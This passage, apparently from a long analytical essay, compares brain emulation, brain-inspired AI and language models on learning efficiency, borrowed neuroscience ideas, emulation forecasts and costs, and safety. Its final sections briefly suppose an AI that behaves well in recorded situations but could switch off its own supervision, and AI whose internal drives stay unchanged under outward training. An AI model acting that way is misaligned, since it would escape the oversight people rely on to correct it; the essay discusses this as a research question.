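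The method suits knowledge that can be put into words or code. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes a November 2026 test in which nine language models each controlled a simulated humanoid robot. The models had five practice runs per task and could save instructions for themselves before facing new scenes. All nine earned full marks for moving through a warehouse, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts across ten tasks. But no model put any laundry into the washing machine, and the models racked five dishes in total over 90 dishwasher trials.

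Grasping was the main difficulty. People improve at it through practice that changes the brain, and a note saying "grip the edge more firmly" is a poor substitute. But the result doesn't prove that frozen weights caused the difficulty, because problems with the controls can be mistaken for a failure to learn. In a separate experiment with real robotic arms, better control software raised Astra's success at standing up three bottles from five of ten attempts to all ten, without changing the model.

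To measure lasting learning, researchers would have to give a system the same job for months and check whether it improves on later tasks without losing earlier skills. They would also need to run a copy without its notes or updated weights, to see how much of the improvement came from them.

### Sutskever's claim

Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people". According to CTech, he gave the example of a model that fixes one bug, introduces a second, and brings back the first when someone complains about the second.

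Sutskever blames this partly on reinforcement learning, which he thinks makes models too narrowly focused. Companies also design the training with tests in mind, so a model resembles a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes good at little else. He suggests that people also benefit from their emotions, which act as a value function, an estimate of how well things are going before the outcome is known. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) also reports his prediction that increasing scale another hundredfold would make a difference but not transform what AI can do.

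The ARC-AGI-3 results are the clearest evidence against him. Ten months after the interview, a model needed fewer moves than most people to master games that were new to it. This shows that poor generalisation is not a fixed property of language models, but it doesn't refute his prediction about scale, because the improvement may have come from new methods.

Another reply is that evolution prepared people for the tasks they learn quickly. This explains sight and movement well but programming less well, because programming is too recent for evolution to have favoured people who are good at it. However, programming uses much older abilities, such as reasoning about causes, so evolution could still have helped indirectly.

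Sutskever's claim looks stronger in everyday work. TecStudio relays complaints that GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the perfect score, repeats steps in loops during long tasks. The model also scored no higher than GPT-6 Astra on a standard index of coding ability. Users' complaints are weak evidence, but they describe much the same kind of failure as the returning bug. Even if Sutskever is right about the gap, broader training might fix the causes he lists without any new idea from neuroscience.

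### Separating the algorithm from the head start

To show that the gap comes from an algorithm specific to the brain, researchers would have to rule out the other explanations one at a time. They could start by recording what a group of children see, hear and do over several years, then train ordinary networks on the recordings. If the networks learned new words and grammar as quickly as the children, richer data would explain the gap. A network learning from recordings can't act or ask questions as a child does, so the researchers would also need a version of the experiment in which it could.

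If a gap remained, engineers could give the network a better starting point. An outer loop would search over many simulated lifetimes for initial wiring and biases that make learning fast, passing no more than 750 megabytes to each new generation. The network would then learn by backpropagation from as much data as a child gets. If its κ rose towards 10 and it formed questions as children do, the starting point that evolution gives children would explain the difference, and engineers could keep using backpropagation.

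The evidence would favour a brain-specific algorithm if those networks still fell short of people, and replacing backpropagation with a rule taken from neuroscience closed the gap. The data, the starting point and the number of passes through it would have to stay the same. Researchers would also have to block the corresponding process in young animals and find that the animals then needed many more examples to learn. Without that step, the researchers would have found a better learning algorithm but not shown that brains use it.

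## Whether findings about the brain have improved AI

Even if brains have a better learning algorithm, engineers can use it only if someone finds it and it works in a machine. Past attempts to borrow from the brain give some idea of how likely that is. Supporters of neuroscience-inspired AI cite several successes, but an example helps their case only if the idea came from neuroscience and the borrowed part caused the improvement. Most of the famous examples meet one of these conditions more clearly than the other.

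### From the visual cortex to convolutional networks

Convolutional networks, which dominated computer vision in the 2010s, have the clearest biological origins. From the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells responded to an edge at a particular angle in a particular place, and others to the same edge anywhere within a small region. Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron, an image-recognition network published in 1980, alternated layers of units modelled on these two kinds of cell. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network by backpropagation to read handwritten digits.

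Each unit in a convolutional layer receives input from a small patch of the image, and units at different positions use the same weights:

y(i, j) = φ(Σ w(a, b) · x(i + a, j + b))

Here x is the brightness at each point, and the sum runs over the patch. For an image of 200 by 200 pixels and a layer with one unit per pixel, the layer would need 1.6 billion weights if every unit received input from the whole image. Limiting each unit to a patch of 3 by 3 pixels reduces this to 360,000, and using the same weights for every unit reduces it to nine.

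The idea of connecting each unit to a local patch of the image came from neuroscience, and it helps because a network with fewer weights needs fewer examples. Using exactly the same weights for every patch has no direct equivalent in a brain, where each synapse changes separately. Vision transformers later did as well as convolutional networks without most of this built-in structure, provided they trained on enough images. The borrowed design was an improvement, but more data could eventually replace much of it, as Sutton's Bitter Lesson would predict.

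### Replaying old experiences

In 2015, DeepMind published a network that learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen pixels and the score. It stored its recent experiences and trained on random samples of them, a method called experience replay. Successive moments in a game look much alike, so a network that trained on them in order would keep adjusting to its current situation and forget the others.

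Hassabis and colleagues count experience replay as an idea taken from neuroscience, because the hippocampus also replays recent experiences during rest and sleep. Replay caused much of the gain in performance. When DeepMind switched it off, the average score in the game Breakout fell from about 317 to 10.

It is less clear whether experience replay came from neuroscience. The computer scientist Long-Ji Lin described it in 1992, two years before Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton published their well-known recordings of replay in sleeping rats. DeepMind's Atari network also drew stored experiences at random, while a rat's hippocampus often replays experiences in sequence. Neuroscience probably encouraged DeepMind to use a method that engineers already had.

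### Ideas that went from AI to neuroscience

Temporal-difference learning came from psychology and computer science. Sutton and Andrew Barto developed it partly from psychologists' models of how animals learn to associate a signal with a reward. The learner compares its predictions at successive moments:

δ = r + γ · V(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward just received, V the total reward the learner expects from then on, and γ a number up to 1 that makes distant rewards count for less.

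Suppose a light always comes before some juice worth 1, and γ is 1. At first the learner predicts no reward, so the juice produces an error of 1. After training, the light alone makes the learner predict 1. The unexpected light now produces the error, and the juice produces none. If the juice doesn't come, the error is −1. Wolfram Schultz had recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that behaved much like this, and in 1997 he, Peter Dayan and Read Montague used the algorithm to explain the recordings.

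Distributional reinforcement learning also went from AI to neuroscience. In 2017, DeepMind researchers improved their Atari players by having them predict the whole range of possible rewards instead of the average. One way to do this is to use many predictors that learn different amounts from good and bad surprises. If a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10, a predictor that learns equally from both settles at 5. One that learns three times as much from good surprises settles where 3(10 − v) = v, which is 7.5, and one that learns three times as much from bad surprises settles at 2.5. Will Dabney and colleagues then looked for this pattern in mice, and reported in 2020 that dopamine neurons differ in how large a reward has to be before they respond to it as better than expected.

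These cases are good evidence that brains and machines sometimes solve a problem in similar ways, but no evidence that studying brains improves AI, because the engineers had the algorithms first.

### Grid cells in trained networks

Rats can return home in a roughly straight line without external cues by keeping track of their own movements. *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells* (2008) calls this path integration and describes the grid cells that may perform it. Each of these cells fires whenever the rat reaches any corner of an imaginary triangular grid on the floor.

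In 2018, DeepMind researchers reported in *Nature* that similar patterns had emerged in a network they trained to track its position from its speed and direction. An agent that used the network could take shortcuts. Training seemed to have produced the same solution as evolution, and that solution seemed to help a machine navigate.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues disputed this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained many such networks and found that whether grids formed depended on the modellers' choices, including how the network's output encoded its position. Other networks learned to track their position without forming grids, so a machine doesn't need grid cells for path integration, though they might have helped the 2018 agent in some other way.

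The critique is about what researchers can prove with trained networks, and it does not challenge most of the biology. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, conclude that researchers mostly agree on the purpose of grid cells in animals. They describe the cells as an accurate code for position that supports path integration and that real neurons could plausibly implement.

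### Adding a visual cortex to an image classifier

Researchers can test a borrowed idea more directly by adding it to an existing network. Image classifiers are good candidates for this because an attacker can make them mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice.

Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, put a model of V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual input, in front of ordinary convolutional networks. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) describes the model's parts. Fixed filters respond to stripes of different angles and widths, in proportions that match measurements of real neurons. The filters' outputs pass through functions based on the simple and complex cells that Hubel and Wiesel identified,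 and the model then adds random noise like that of living neurons.

On a combined test of attacks and corrupted images, the new networks outperformed the originals by 18% and the best existing defences by 3%. A reviewer for the 2020 NeurIPS conference, which published the work, supported it but remained "somewhat skeptical", partly because nobody had clearly explained why the added block should protect against attacks.

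*Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) later tested whether the biological measurements mattered, by keeping the filters but spreading their properties evenly instead of in the measured proportions. Robustness to corrupted images fell by 8.72% in relative terms, so following the measurements added robustness that generic filters did not provide.

Other teams use recordings of neurons as an extra training signal. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, made classifiers more robust by penalising internal activity that differed from activity in the visual cortex of mice. Pirlot, Gerum and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs*, used a similar method with recordings from three monkeys, and their network became more accurate. But a network trained on shuffled recordings,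 which paired each image with the brain's response to a different one, came within 0.4% of the first network's accuracy. The gain in accuracy therefore depended little on how a monkey's brain represents images. Real recordings did give more protection against attacks than shuffled ones.

Engineers can also get this protection without drawing on the brain, by including attacks in the training data. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) compared networks trained this way with neurons in the monkey visual cortex and found that the networks may already be as robust. *A comment on Guo et al* (2022) replied that recordings of a few neurons can't show how robust the whole population is. If the original comparison holds, copying the monkey neurons would do little to make these networks more robust.

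### Tuning speech and language models on brain scans

In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) further trained three small speech models to predict functional MRI scans of people listening to 6.4 hours of stories. Two of the three became about 30% better at predicting new scans of the brain's language areas. The models also improved on most of the practical tasks tested, such as identifying the purpose of a spoken command. Models trained on shuffled scans did not improve, which is good evidence that the real scans contained useful information.

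Moussa and colleagues also tuned one of the speech models on the internal activity of Llama 2, a text model, in response to the same stories. This version did slightly better than the brain-tuned one on the two tasks where brain-tuning had helped most, which makes the brain-tuning result less impressive. The benefit of brain-tuning also shrank as the speech models got larger.

In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) later combined scans from several people and improved the prediction of brain activity by up to 50%. But on practical tasks, the brain-tuned model only matched one tuned on Llama 2. Speech models seem to lack some knowledge of meaning, which they can acquire from brain scans or, far more cheaply, from a text model.

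In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) instead trained text models to become worse at predicting brain scans while remaining equally good at predicting words. On more than 200 sets of language tasks, these models did worse overall than models trained the same way with shuffled scans. Merlin and Toneva conclude that resemblance to the brain is important for linguistic skill.

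A simpler explanation is that a reader's brain activity depends on the grammar and meaning of a sentence, so a model that has to discard whatever predicts this activity will also discard some information about grammar and meaning. The experiment shows that brains and language models share useful information, but not that brains have any to add to the models. Comparing the brain-tuned models with the original models tests this more directly, and the brain-tuned models did better in most settings but worse in others.

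### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025, Sapient, an AI company in Singapore, released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) presents it as a brain-inspired design with 27 million parameters that learned from only about 1,000 examples. It has a slow part for planning and a fast part for details, loosely modelled on how brain regions operate on different timescales. Sapient reported a score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids.

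ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmark, tested HRM on hidden puzzles, where it scored 32%, and then changed the model's parts one at a time. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports the results.

| Change | Effect on the public puzzles |
|---|---|
| An ordinary transformer of the same size in place of the two-speed design | Score within about 5 points of HRM's |
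| Two passes through the model instead of one | 13 points higher |
| Eight passes instead of one | Score doubled |
| Training only on examples from the puzzles in the test | 31% instead of 41% |

Most of HRM's success therefore came from passing each answer back through the model to improve it, and from training on the example grids of the puzzles it had to solve. The two-speed design added at most a few points, and the extra computation it used may explain even those. The loop could also be described as inspired by biology, since brains are full of loops, but ARC Prize points out that an earlier network, the Universal Transformer, already had a similar one.

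The Tiny Recursive Model, a simpler successor to HRM, supports this conclusion. It replaced HRM's two networks with one and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 with only 7 million parameters, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Both models are less general than their scores suggest. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that the smaller model solves nothing without the correct label for each puzzle. The labels also make the models much larger than their stated sizes. HRM's 27 million parameters, for example, don't include about 449 million numbers in the table that stores what it has learned about each label, as Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026) note in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*.

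Neri and colleagues added another level of nested processing to HRM and two related models, but it gave no consistent advantage. However, they used so little computing power that every version failed on almost all the puzzles, and they do not conclude whether the extra level can help.

### Claims from brain-inspired companies

HRM is unusual because outsiders examined it in detail within weeks. Many other claims still rest on the developers' own tests. In 2025 the company Pathway introduced Dragon Hatchling, a language model architecture presented as a link between transformers and models of the brain, and *BDH-CQ* (2026) continues that work. Pathway reported that the original design rivalled transformers like GPT-2 of the same size. Matching GPT-2, which dates from 2019, would make Dragon Hatchling an interesting alternative to transformers but not an improvement on them.

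A result from November 2026 has much better controls. Kapitonova and Ball (2026), in *Distilling Neural Population Geometry into Transformers and GRUs for Motor Control*, work at a company called NeuroMentum AI and the University of Freiburg. They trained networks to reach for targets with a simulated arm that has two joints and six muscles. During training they minimised

(reaching error) − α · ρ

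where ρ measures how closely the network's internal activity correlates with recordings from a monkey's motor cortex during similar reaches, and α sets how much this counts. The finished network needs no brain data.

They also tried other training signals in place of the recordings, including the monkeys' hand movements. The table gives the transformers' median squared error, in square millimetres, on the targets used in training.

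| Extra training signal | Monkey 1 | Monkey 2 | Monkey 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 31.4 | 28.2 |
| Brain recordings matched with the wrong reaches | 39.4 | 28.5 | 30.1 |
| Hand movements | 9.8 | 15.8 | 16.8 |
| Brain recordings | 12.2 | 8.6 | 15.9 |

Across all the networks, brain recordings reduced the squared error on practised targets by 12.9% to 72.5%. Squaring exaggerates the largest reduction, in which the typical error in each direction fell from about 5.6 millimetres to 2.9. The mismatched recordings failed, which shows that the brain data mattered. But the hand movements, which anyone can record with a camera, produced 88% of the average improvement in the table. Of all 18 comparisons, including those with new targets, brain recordings gave the lowest error in ten and hand movements in eight.

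This is some of the best evidence that a machine can learn something from brain data that it does not learn from behaviour alone. The extra benefit was small, though, and the task was far simpler than controlling a real robot. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that most work of this kind uses brain signals to adjust or constrain a model, often one already trained on other data. It suggests using recordings from the brain's touch areas to guide robots, for which ordinary training data is scarcer than text.

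### What transformers owe to neuroscience

Sceptics of neuroscience-inspired AI can point out that engineers developed the transformer, the most successful AI architecture. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017 for machine translation and designed it to train quickly on many processors at once. Its central operation, attention, compares each word with the others and takes a weighted average of the information they carry. The name comes from psychology, but engineers had devised the calculation a few years earlier to match words in one language with words in another.

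Transformers still derive partly from neuroscience. They consist largely of units that add up weighted inputs, an idea that goes back to the model of a neuron that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943. In the 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built a network of such units that learned by changing its weights. Without this line of research, Google might have had no large neural networks to improve.

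But AI took these ideas from neuroscience decades ago, so they are weak evidence of where the next advance will come from. McCulloch, Rosenblatt and Fukushima borrowed simple, general facts about brains when engineers had few designs to choose from. Engineers can now test thousands of variations on a design without consulting a neuroscientist. Hassabis and colleagues could reply that such searches tend to stay close to what already works, and that studying the brain may lead to more distant designs. That is a reasonable argument for funding some of this research, though none of the recent experiments has yet produced a design that the leading AI companies need.

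### A fair test of borrowed ideas

The strongest experiments so far compared a brain-derived component with several substitutes, and a convincing test would include all of these comparisons. Researchers would compare the new system with the best ordinary network they could build using the same data, number of parameters and computing power, and tune both with equal effort. They would also replace the brain-derived component with a scrambled version, to check whether the biology matters, and with a cheaper source of similar information, such as hand movements or a text model. Neri and colleagues add that such a comparison needs repeated training runs and criteria for success set in advance.

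The test should cover models of several sizes, because the benefit of brain-tuning shrank as speech models grew. An advantage limited to small models would be useful for hearing aids or cheap robots but would do little for general AI.

Even this would not show where good ideas come from. To find out, a funder could ask neuroscientists and engineers to propose changes to the same network and record their reasons in advance, then have an outside team test every proposal on the same budget. If the proposals based on findings about the brain succeeded more often than the engineers' own ideas, and still helped when the network was a hundred times larger, studying the brain would be a good way to improve AI. If they did no better, neuroscience-inspired AI would have to rely on some discovery that neuroscientists have yet to make.

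## Which route could arrive first and what each means for safety

The leading AI companies are pursuing general AI mainly through behavioural models, which they train further by reinforcement learning. To arrive first, another route would have to overtake systems that people already use. The order matters for safety because a safer kind of AI can't prevent harm from a more dangerous kind that is already running.

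### Forecasts for emulation and AGI

In a January 2026 Asimov Press essay, Schons estimates that an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's, could arrive in three to eight years if someone invested about $100 million. If that works, he expects emulations of a mouse brain and eventually a human brain to follow. He calls his figures optimistic and says they have large error bars.

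Forecasts of AGI also vary widely, partly because people define it differently. Greg Brockman of OpenAI has suggested that people may one day say AGI arrived in September 2026. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, gives a guess of within 20 years, and probably within five to ten.

| Goal | Forecaster | Date | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation of a fly or larval zebrafish | Schons | 2029–2034 | About $100 million |
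| Emulation of a mouse | Schons | 2030s, or ten years later | About $1 billion, or ten times as much |
| Emulation of a human | Schons | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | Tens of billions of dollars, or ten times as much |
| AGI by any route | The memo's author | Probably 2031–2036, otherwise by 2046 | No estimate |

If Schons's optimistic date of the "late 2040s" means 2048, a human emulation would arrive 12 to 17 years after AGI on the memo author's likeliest dates. The author concludes that the two sets of forecasts have essentially no overlap. That is a little too strong, since AGI in 2046 would come only two years before the emulation.

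Eon Systems is much more ambitious. It plans to emulate a mouse brain by early 2028, as a step towards its long-term goal of emulating a human one, The Decoder reported. The main US government programme for mapping the mouse brain aims to have scanned about a thirtieth of it by 2028, according to Schons. Eon could run a network of the right size by then, because that takes only a few chips, but it would have to guess most of the wiring.

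Schons's dates depend on far more money than the field now receives. The memo puts funding for emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. Spending $30 billion by 2048 would mean about $1.4 billion a year, roughly 50 times as much.

Even then, Schons expects the first human emulation to be a generic human rather than a copy of a particular person, because researchers would combine data from many brains. According to the memo, he also predicts that its synapses would be frozen. This seems to be a mistake, because the essay says any viable emulation must include wiring that changes with activity.

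It is harder to predict when neuroscience-inspired AI could arrive than when emulation could, because neuroscience-inspired AI depends on a discovery. The steps to emulation are known, and each has a rough cost estimate, but nobody knows how many experiments it will take to find the brain's learning rule, or whether that rule will be useful in a machine.

### Whether AI could speed up emulation

Better AI would bring emulation closer. Jain and Lichtman (2026) argue that AI will drive much of the further progress in brain mapping and allow sophisticated simulations of neural circuits. Schons credits PATHFINDER, Google's tracing program, with reducing human proofreading about 80-fold.

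He nevertheless doubts that such gains will multiply across a project with dozens of steps that depend on one another. If AI can speed up a share f of the work by a factor of s, the whole project speeds up by

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Suppose the work would take 22 years without AI. If AI makes half of it 100 times faster, the other half still takes 11 years, so the project finishes in about 2037. If AI makes 90% of the work only ten times faster, the project takes about four years. The share of the work that AI can help with therefore matters more than how much AI speeds it up. Schons thinks chemistry and physics limit how fast the main steps can go, because researchers have to handle real tissue.

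Even if AI greatly sped up emulation research, emulation might not arrive first, because an AI that could take over 90% of a neuroscience research programme would already meet some definitions of AGI. Emulation could still arrive first if AI became excellent at narrow jobs such as tracing neurons and then stopped improving, or if governments stopped companies from making it more general.

### Emulation after AGI

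The memo also estimates how long a human emulation would take if AGI arrived tomorrow.

| Step | Months | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the rules by which neurons respond and change | 3–12 | Each batch of laboratory-grown neurons takes one to three months to mature |
| Scanning, emulating and testing a mouse brain | 2–4 | Each failed attempt costs weeks or months |
| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 | Researchers have to prepare and image the tissue |
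| Total | 7–20 | The steps mostly have to happen in sequence |

The author's most optimistic total is "roughly 6 months", but the lowest figures add up to seven months. The author expects the work to take over a year. The memo's summary suggests several years, which would require a lot to go wrong.

The author used Claude extensively for the writing and the rough calculations. The arithmetic mostly holds up, but many of the inputs are guesses. The largest assumption is that AGI would remove every obstacle except the physical ones. The author attributes this ability to "superintelligent AI", a system far more capable than people. An AGI that only matched a well-educated adult would speed up the research much less, so a year looks more like a minimum than a best guess.

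Equipment could add to the delay. The memo estimates that scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 fast microscopes. That rises to 48,000 to finish in four months or 96,000 to finish in two, and factories would have to build the microscopes during the earlier steps.

### How many emulations could run

The memo's central estimate is that one emulation needs the equivalent of 20,000 H100 chips, mainly to hold its synapses in memory. Its author expects the world to have the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026:

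40,000,000 / 20,000 = 2,000 emulations

That would use every AI chip in the world. The estimate also assumes that modellers can delete many of the weakest synapses to save memory, but nobody has shown that this is harmless in a detailed brain simulation. Keeping all the synapses would take 3.5 petabytes of memory, or about 44,000 chips with 80 gigabytes each.

| Treatment of weak synapses | Chips per emulation | Emulations on all 40 million chips | Emulations on 1% of them |
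|---|---|---|---|
| Delete most | 10,000 | 4,000 | 40 |
| Delete a moderate share | 20,000 | 2,000 | 20 |
| Keep all | 44,000 | About 900 | 9 |

People usually convert newer chips into H100 equivalents by computing speed, but memory limits an emulation. If a new chip is five times as fast as an H100 but has only three times the memory, these figures are too high.

Emulations couldn't think very fast either. A brain model that advances in steps of 100 microseconds has to compute each step within that time to keep up with a living brain. If 20,000 chips share the work, each handles 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to update them. The emulation could therefore run at most nine times as fast as a person, even if messages between chips took no time. The author estimates that it would run about five times as fast.

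At $2 per chip per hour, an emulation costs $40,000 an hour to run. If it runs at one to five times human speed, the equivalent of an hour of human work costs $8,000 to $40,000, or 40 to 200 times the $200 an hour a senior employee costs. The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Robin Hanson's economy of copied workers would be impossible at these prices. Computing will get cheaper, but that will also make other AI cheaper, and the memo predicts that emulations will never compete with it on cost.

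### Partial success on the way to emulation

Some people worried about AI would like emulation to arrive first but fear that pursuing it would lead to another kind of AI instead. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Steven Byrnes wrote in 2023 that such people, including himself, had traditionally considered emulation before AGI desirable but unrealistic. He cited a report from the 2011 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. Part of the difficulty is that anyone trying to emulate a brain would learn how parts of it work, and AI developers could use that knowledge before the emulation was finished.

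*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues against the research itself because partial results could help AI developers before a human emulation is possible. An emulation needs accurate models of many things, including how neurons fire, how synapses change over days, and how different regions work together. Researchers will master some of these long before others, and AI developers can take one useful part and train the rest of the system by ordinary methods.

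A toy calculation shows the force of the argument. Suppose that an emulation requires ten separate discoveries, each with an even chance of happening by 2045. The chance of having all ten by then is

(1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%

The chance of having at least three of the discoveries is 94.5%. If any three are enough to build a powerful brain-inspired AI, that AI will almost certainly arrive before the emulation. In reality the discoveries would not be independent, since a better microscope would help with several at once. They would therefore be more likely to all arrive together, but the emulation still could not be built until the last one was made.

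The weak point is the assumption that a few discoveries would be enough. The article accepts that AI has gained little from neuroscience in recent years, but attributes this to neuroscience not having progressed far enough to give AI developers much to use. That may be right, but then the past can't confirm the danger. The LessWrong memo takes the opposite view, estimating that a $100 million investment in emulation would bring AGI forward by about a day on average. But an average can conceal a small chance of a large effect, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of bringing AGI forward by three years also averages out at about a day.

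Emulation researchers could try to keep their results secret, or copy the brain without learning how it works. According to the article, a project lasting many years is unlikely to prevent leaks. Copying without understanding also seems impractical, because modellers have to simplify neurons and test those simplifications on small circuits. A project could avoid studying long-term plasticity, which may be the most valuable part for AI, but its emulation then couldn't learn.

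A neuroscientist at Flourish, a company said to have $500 million in funding, describes collecting brain data to help discover the brain's "core algorithm". That funding is about five times what Schons thinks a project to emulate a fly or fish would need. If the figure is right, investors are already spending more on finding the brain's principles than on copying it.

Connectomics may be an exception to the argument. In the comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a researcher, evidently Byrnes, agrees that a project that came close to a human emulation would produce dangerous knowledge first. But he thinks that mapping whole brains would reveal little new about the cortex's learning algorithm. If the cortex is fairly uniform, small studies can already measure most of what a large map would show. A large map would help more with the innate drives, which depend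 on a few thousand distinct groups of neurons in the steering subsystem. Researchers characterise about ten of these groups a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years, so he wants to use connectomes to choose which to study first.

The article's author replies that the argument is aimed at projects to build a complete emulation, and is unsure whether connectomics alone would help AI developers. The author wants to delay AGI for as long as possible, while the commenter thinks a small risk of speeding it up is worth taking for research that could make it safer.

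### What an emulation would offer for safety

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people want them to. Emulation appeals to some alignment researchers because a faithful copy of a human would have human motives without anyone specifying them. They have suggested running copies of trusted people to oversee other AI, gradually making one copy more intelligent, or studying a copy to learn about human values.

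All of this requires a very accurate copy. According to the memo, antidepressants alter emotional processing, benzodiazepines impair memory, and a small variation in a single gene measurably affects how people think. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for plasticity might therefore behave like someone on a long course of drugs. If modellers used machine learning to fill gaps in their knowledge, the emulation might behave like a person for 30 seconds and then slowly become something else.

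Even a perfect copy of a person's brain would have human flaws. People don't always behave well when they have unusual power, and an emulation would be in a stranger position than any person has been in. Whoever controlled the computer could also alter the emulation. Making it more intelligent would be a much larger change than giving a person medicine, and the effects on its character would be harder to predict.

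Copying a trusted person also copies that person's weaknesses. If 20 different people oversee an AI, and each has an independent 10% chance of taking a particular bribe, the chance that a majority take it is less than one in a million. With 20 copies of one person in the same situation, that chance could be as high as 10%.

The other objection is timing. Schons lost some confidence in emulation as a way to make AI safer because other AI development is moving so fast. If AGI were built in 2033, for example, a trustworthy emulation in 2048 would come too late to oversee it.

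The memo's author sees one case in which emulation might arrive in time, which is an international halt to AI development. Even so, starting early would help only if the halt ended in the short interval between the date when emulation would arrive with the extra work and the date when it would arrive without it. If the halt has a constant risk h of collapsing each month, emulation takes T months, and early investment saves Δ months, the chance of this is

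e^(−hT) − e^(−h(T + Δ)) ≈ hΔ · e^(−hT)

This is largest when h = 1/T. With T = 12 and a saving of 0.3 months, which is the author's estimate for $100 million, it is about 0.9%. The author uses 0.3%, then allows a 1% chance that such a halt happens and emulations prove useful, and assumes that having them in time would reduce the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points:

0.003 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000003

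The $100 million would therefore have about a three-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe. The 1% comes from multiplying two guesses of 10%. Raising both to 50% would make the result 25 times as large, so the calculation is more useful for showing what the answer depends on than for judging the investment.

### Human learning without human drives

Brain-inspired AI could have the opposite problem from an emulation and contain too little of human nature. A company that wants a capable system needs the brain's learning algorithm but can supply its own rewards, such as points for finishing a task. In Byrnes's terms, it could build the learning subsystem and leave out the steering subsystem. The result might learn as quickly as a person but lack the innate drives that make most people care about each other.

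In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne propose mapping the deep-brain circuits involved in reward, self-control and social behaviour. They think these circuits could provide clues about how to design reward functions for AI. Most large maps of mammalian brain tissue have covered pieces of cortex, so they contain little information about these circuits.

As the comment on connectomics acknowledges, a connectome doesn't reveal which cells are responsible for compassion, so researchers would also need a theory of what to look for. Evolution also gave people anger, jealousy and a desire for status, so engineers would have to decide which drives to copy. The drives might be hard to separate, since the same circuits could contribute to both loyalty and hostility to outsiders.

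Commercial incentives also favour work on better learning algorithms, which make products more capable, over work on a theory of compassion, which may not. Byrnes has argued that this is why AI researchers mostly ignore the choice of reward function. The safety case for brain-inspired AI therefore depends on someone funding research into human drives before the learning algorithm is ready.

### Human norms without a guarantee

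Behavioural models learn about human values from their training text. The memo gives this as a reason not to wait for emulations, since language models already contain a rich model of human moral reasoning, and researchers can learn more by interviewing living people. Developers can also inspect every number inside a language model and test it thousands of times, which they can't do with a person.

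However, a system can describe a value accurately without acting on it. Marblestone and Payne warn that training on people's ratings, like other methods that shape outward behaviour, seems to leave a model's internal drives unchanged. Their claim is hard to test because nobody can yet reliably read such drives from a model's weights.

As the £5,000 gamble illustrated, records of human choices don't determine what a model does in situations they don't cover. A model that behaves well in every recorded situation may behave badly in a new one, such as having the power to switch off its own supervision. Reinforcement learning adds to the uncertainty because it rewards results that people never demonstrated. An accurate emulation would have an advantage here, because its responses to a new situation would have the same causes as a person's.

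### Results that would settle the order and the safety claims

Emulation could realistically arrive before AGI if a team validated a fly or zebrafish emulation that could learn, then soon mapped a mouse brain at low cost, all while progress in general AI had clearly slowed. If no such small-animal emulation has been validated by 2034, the end of Schons's range, his dates for mouse and human emulations will also have to be later. A partial brain model that made a leading AI system substantially more capable would be the most informative result for the argument about which arrives first.

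Researchers could test the safety claims on a smaller scale. They could run an emulated mouse for several weeks and check whether it treated other mice as living mice do, within their normal range of behaviour, even with small errors in its plasticity rules. For brain-inspired AI, they could train two agents with the same learning algorithm, one with ordinary task rewards and the other with added social rewards based on mapped circuits. They could then give both agents and a language model an unfamiliar opportunity to gain by harming a partner. If the agent with social rewards declined far more often than the other two, and still did so as all three became more capable, engineers would have good reason to study human drives before copying human learning.
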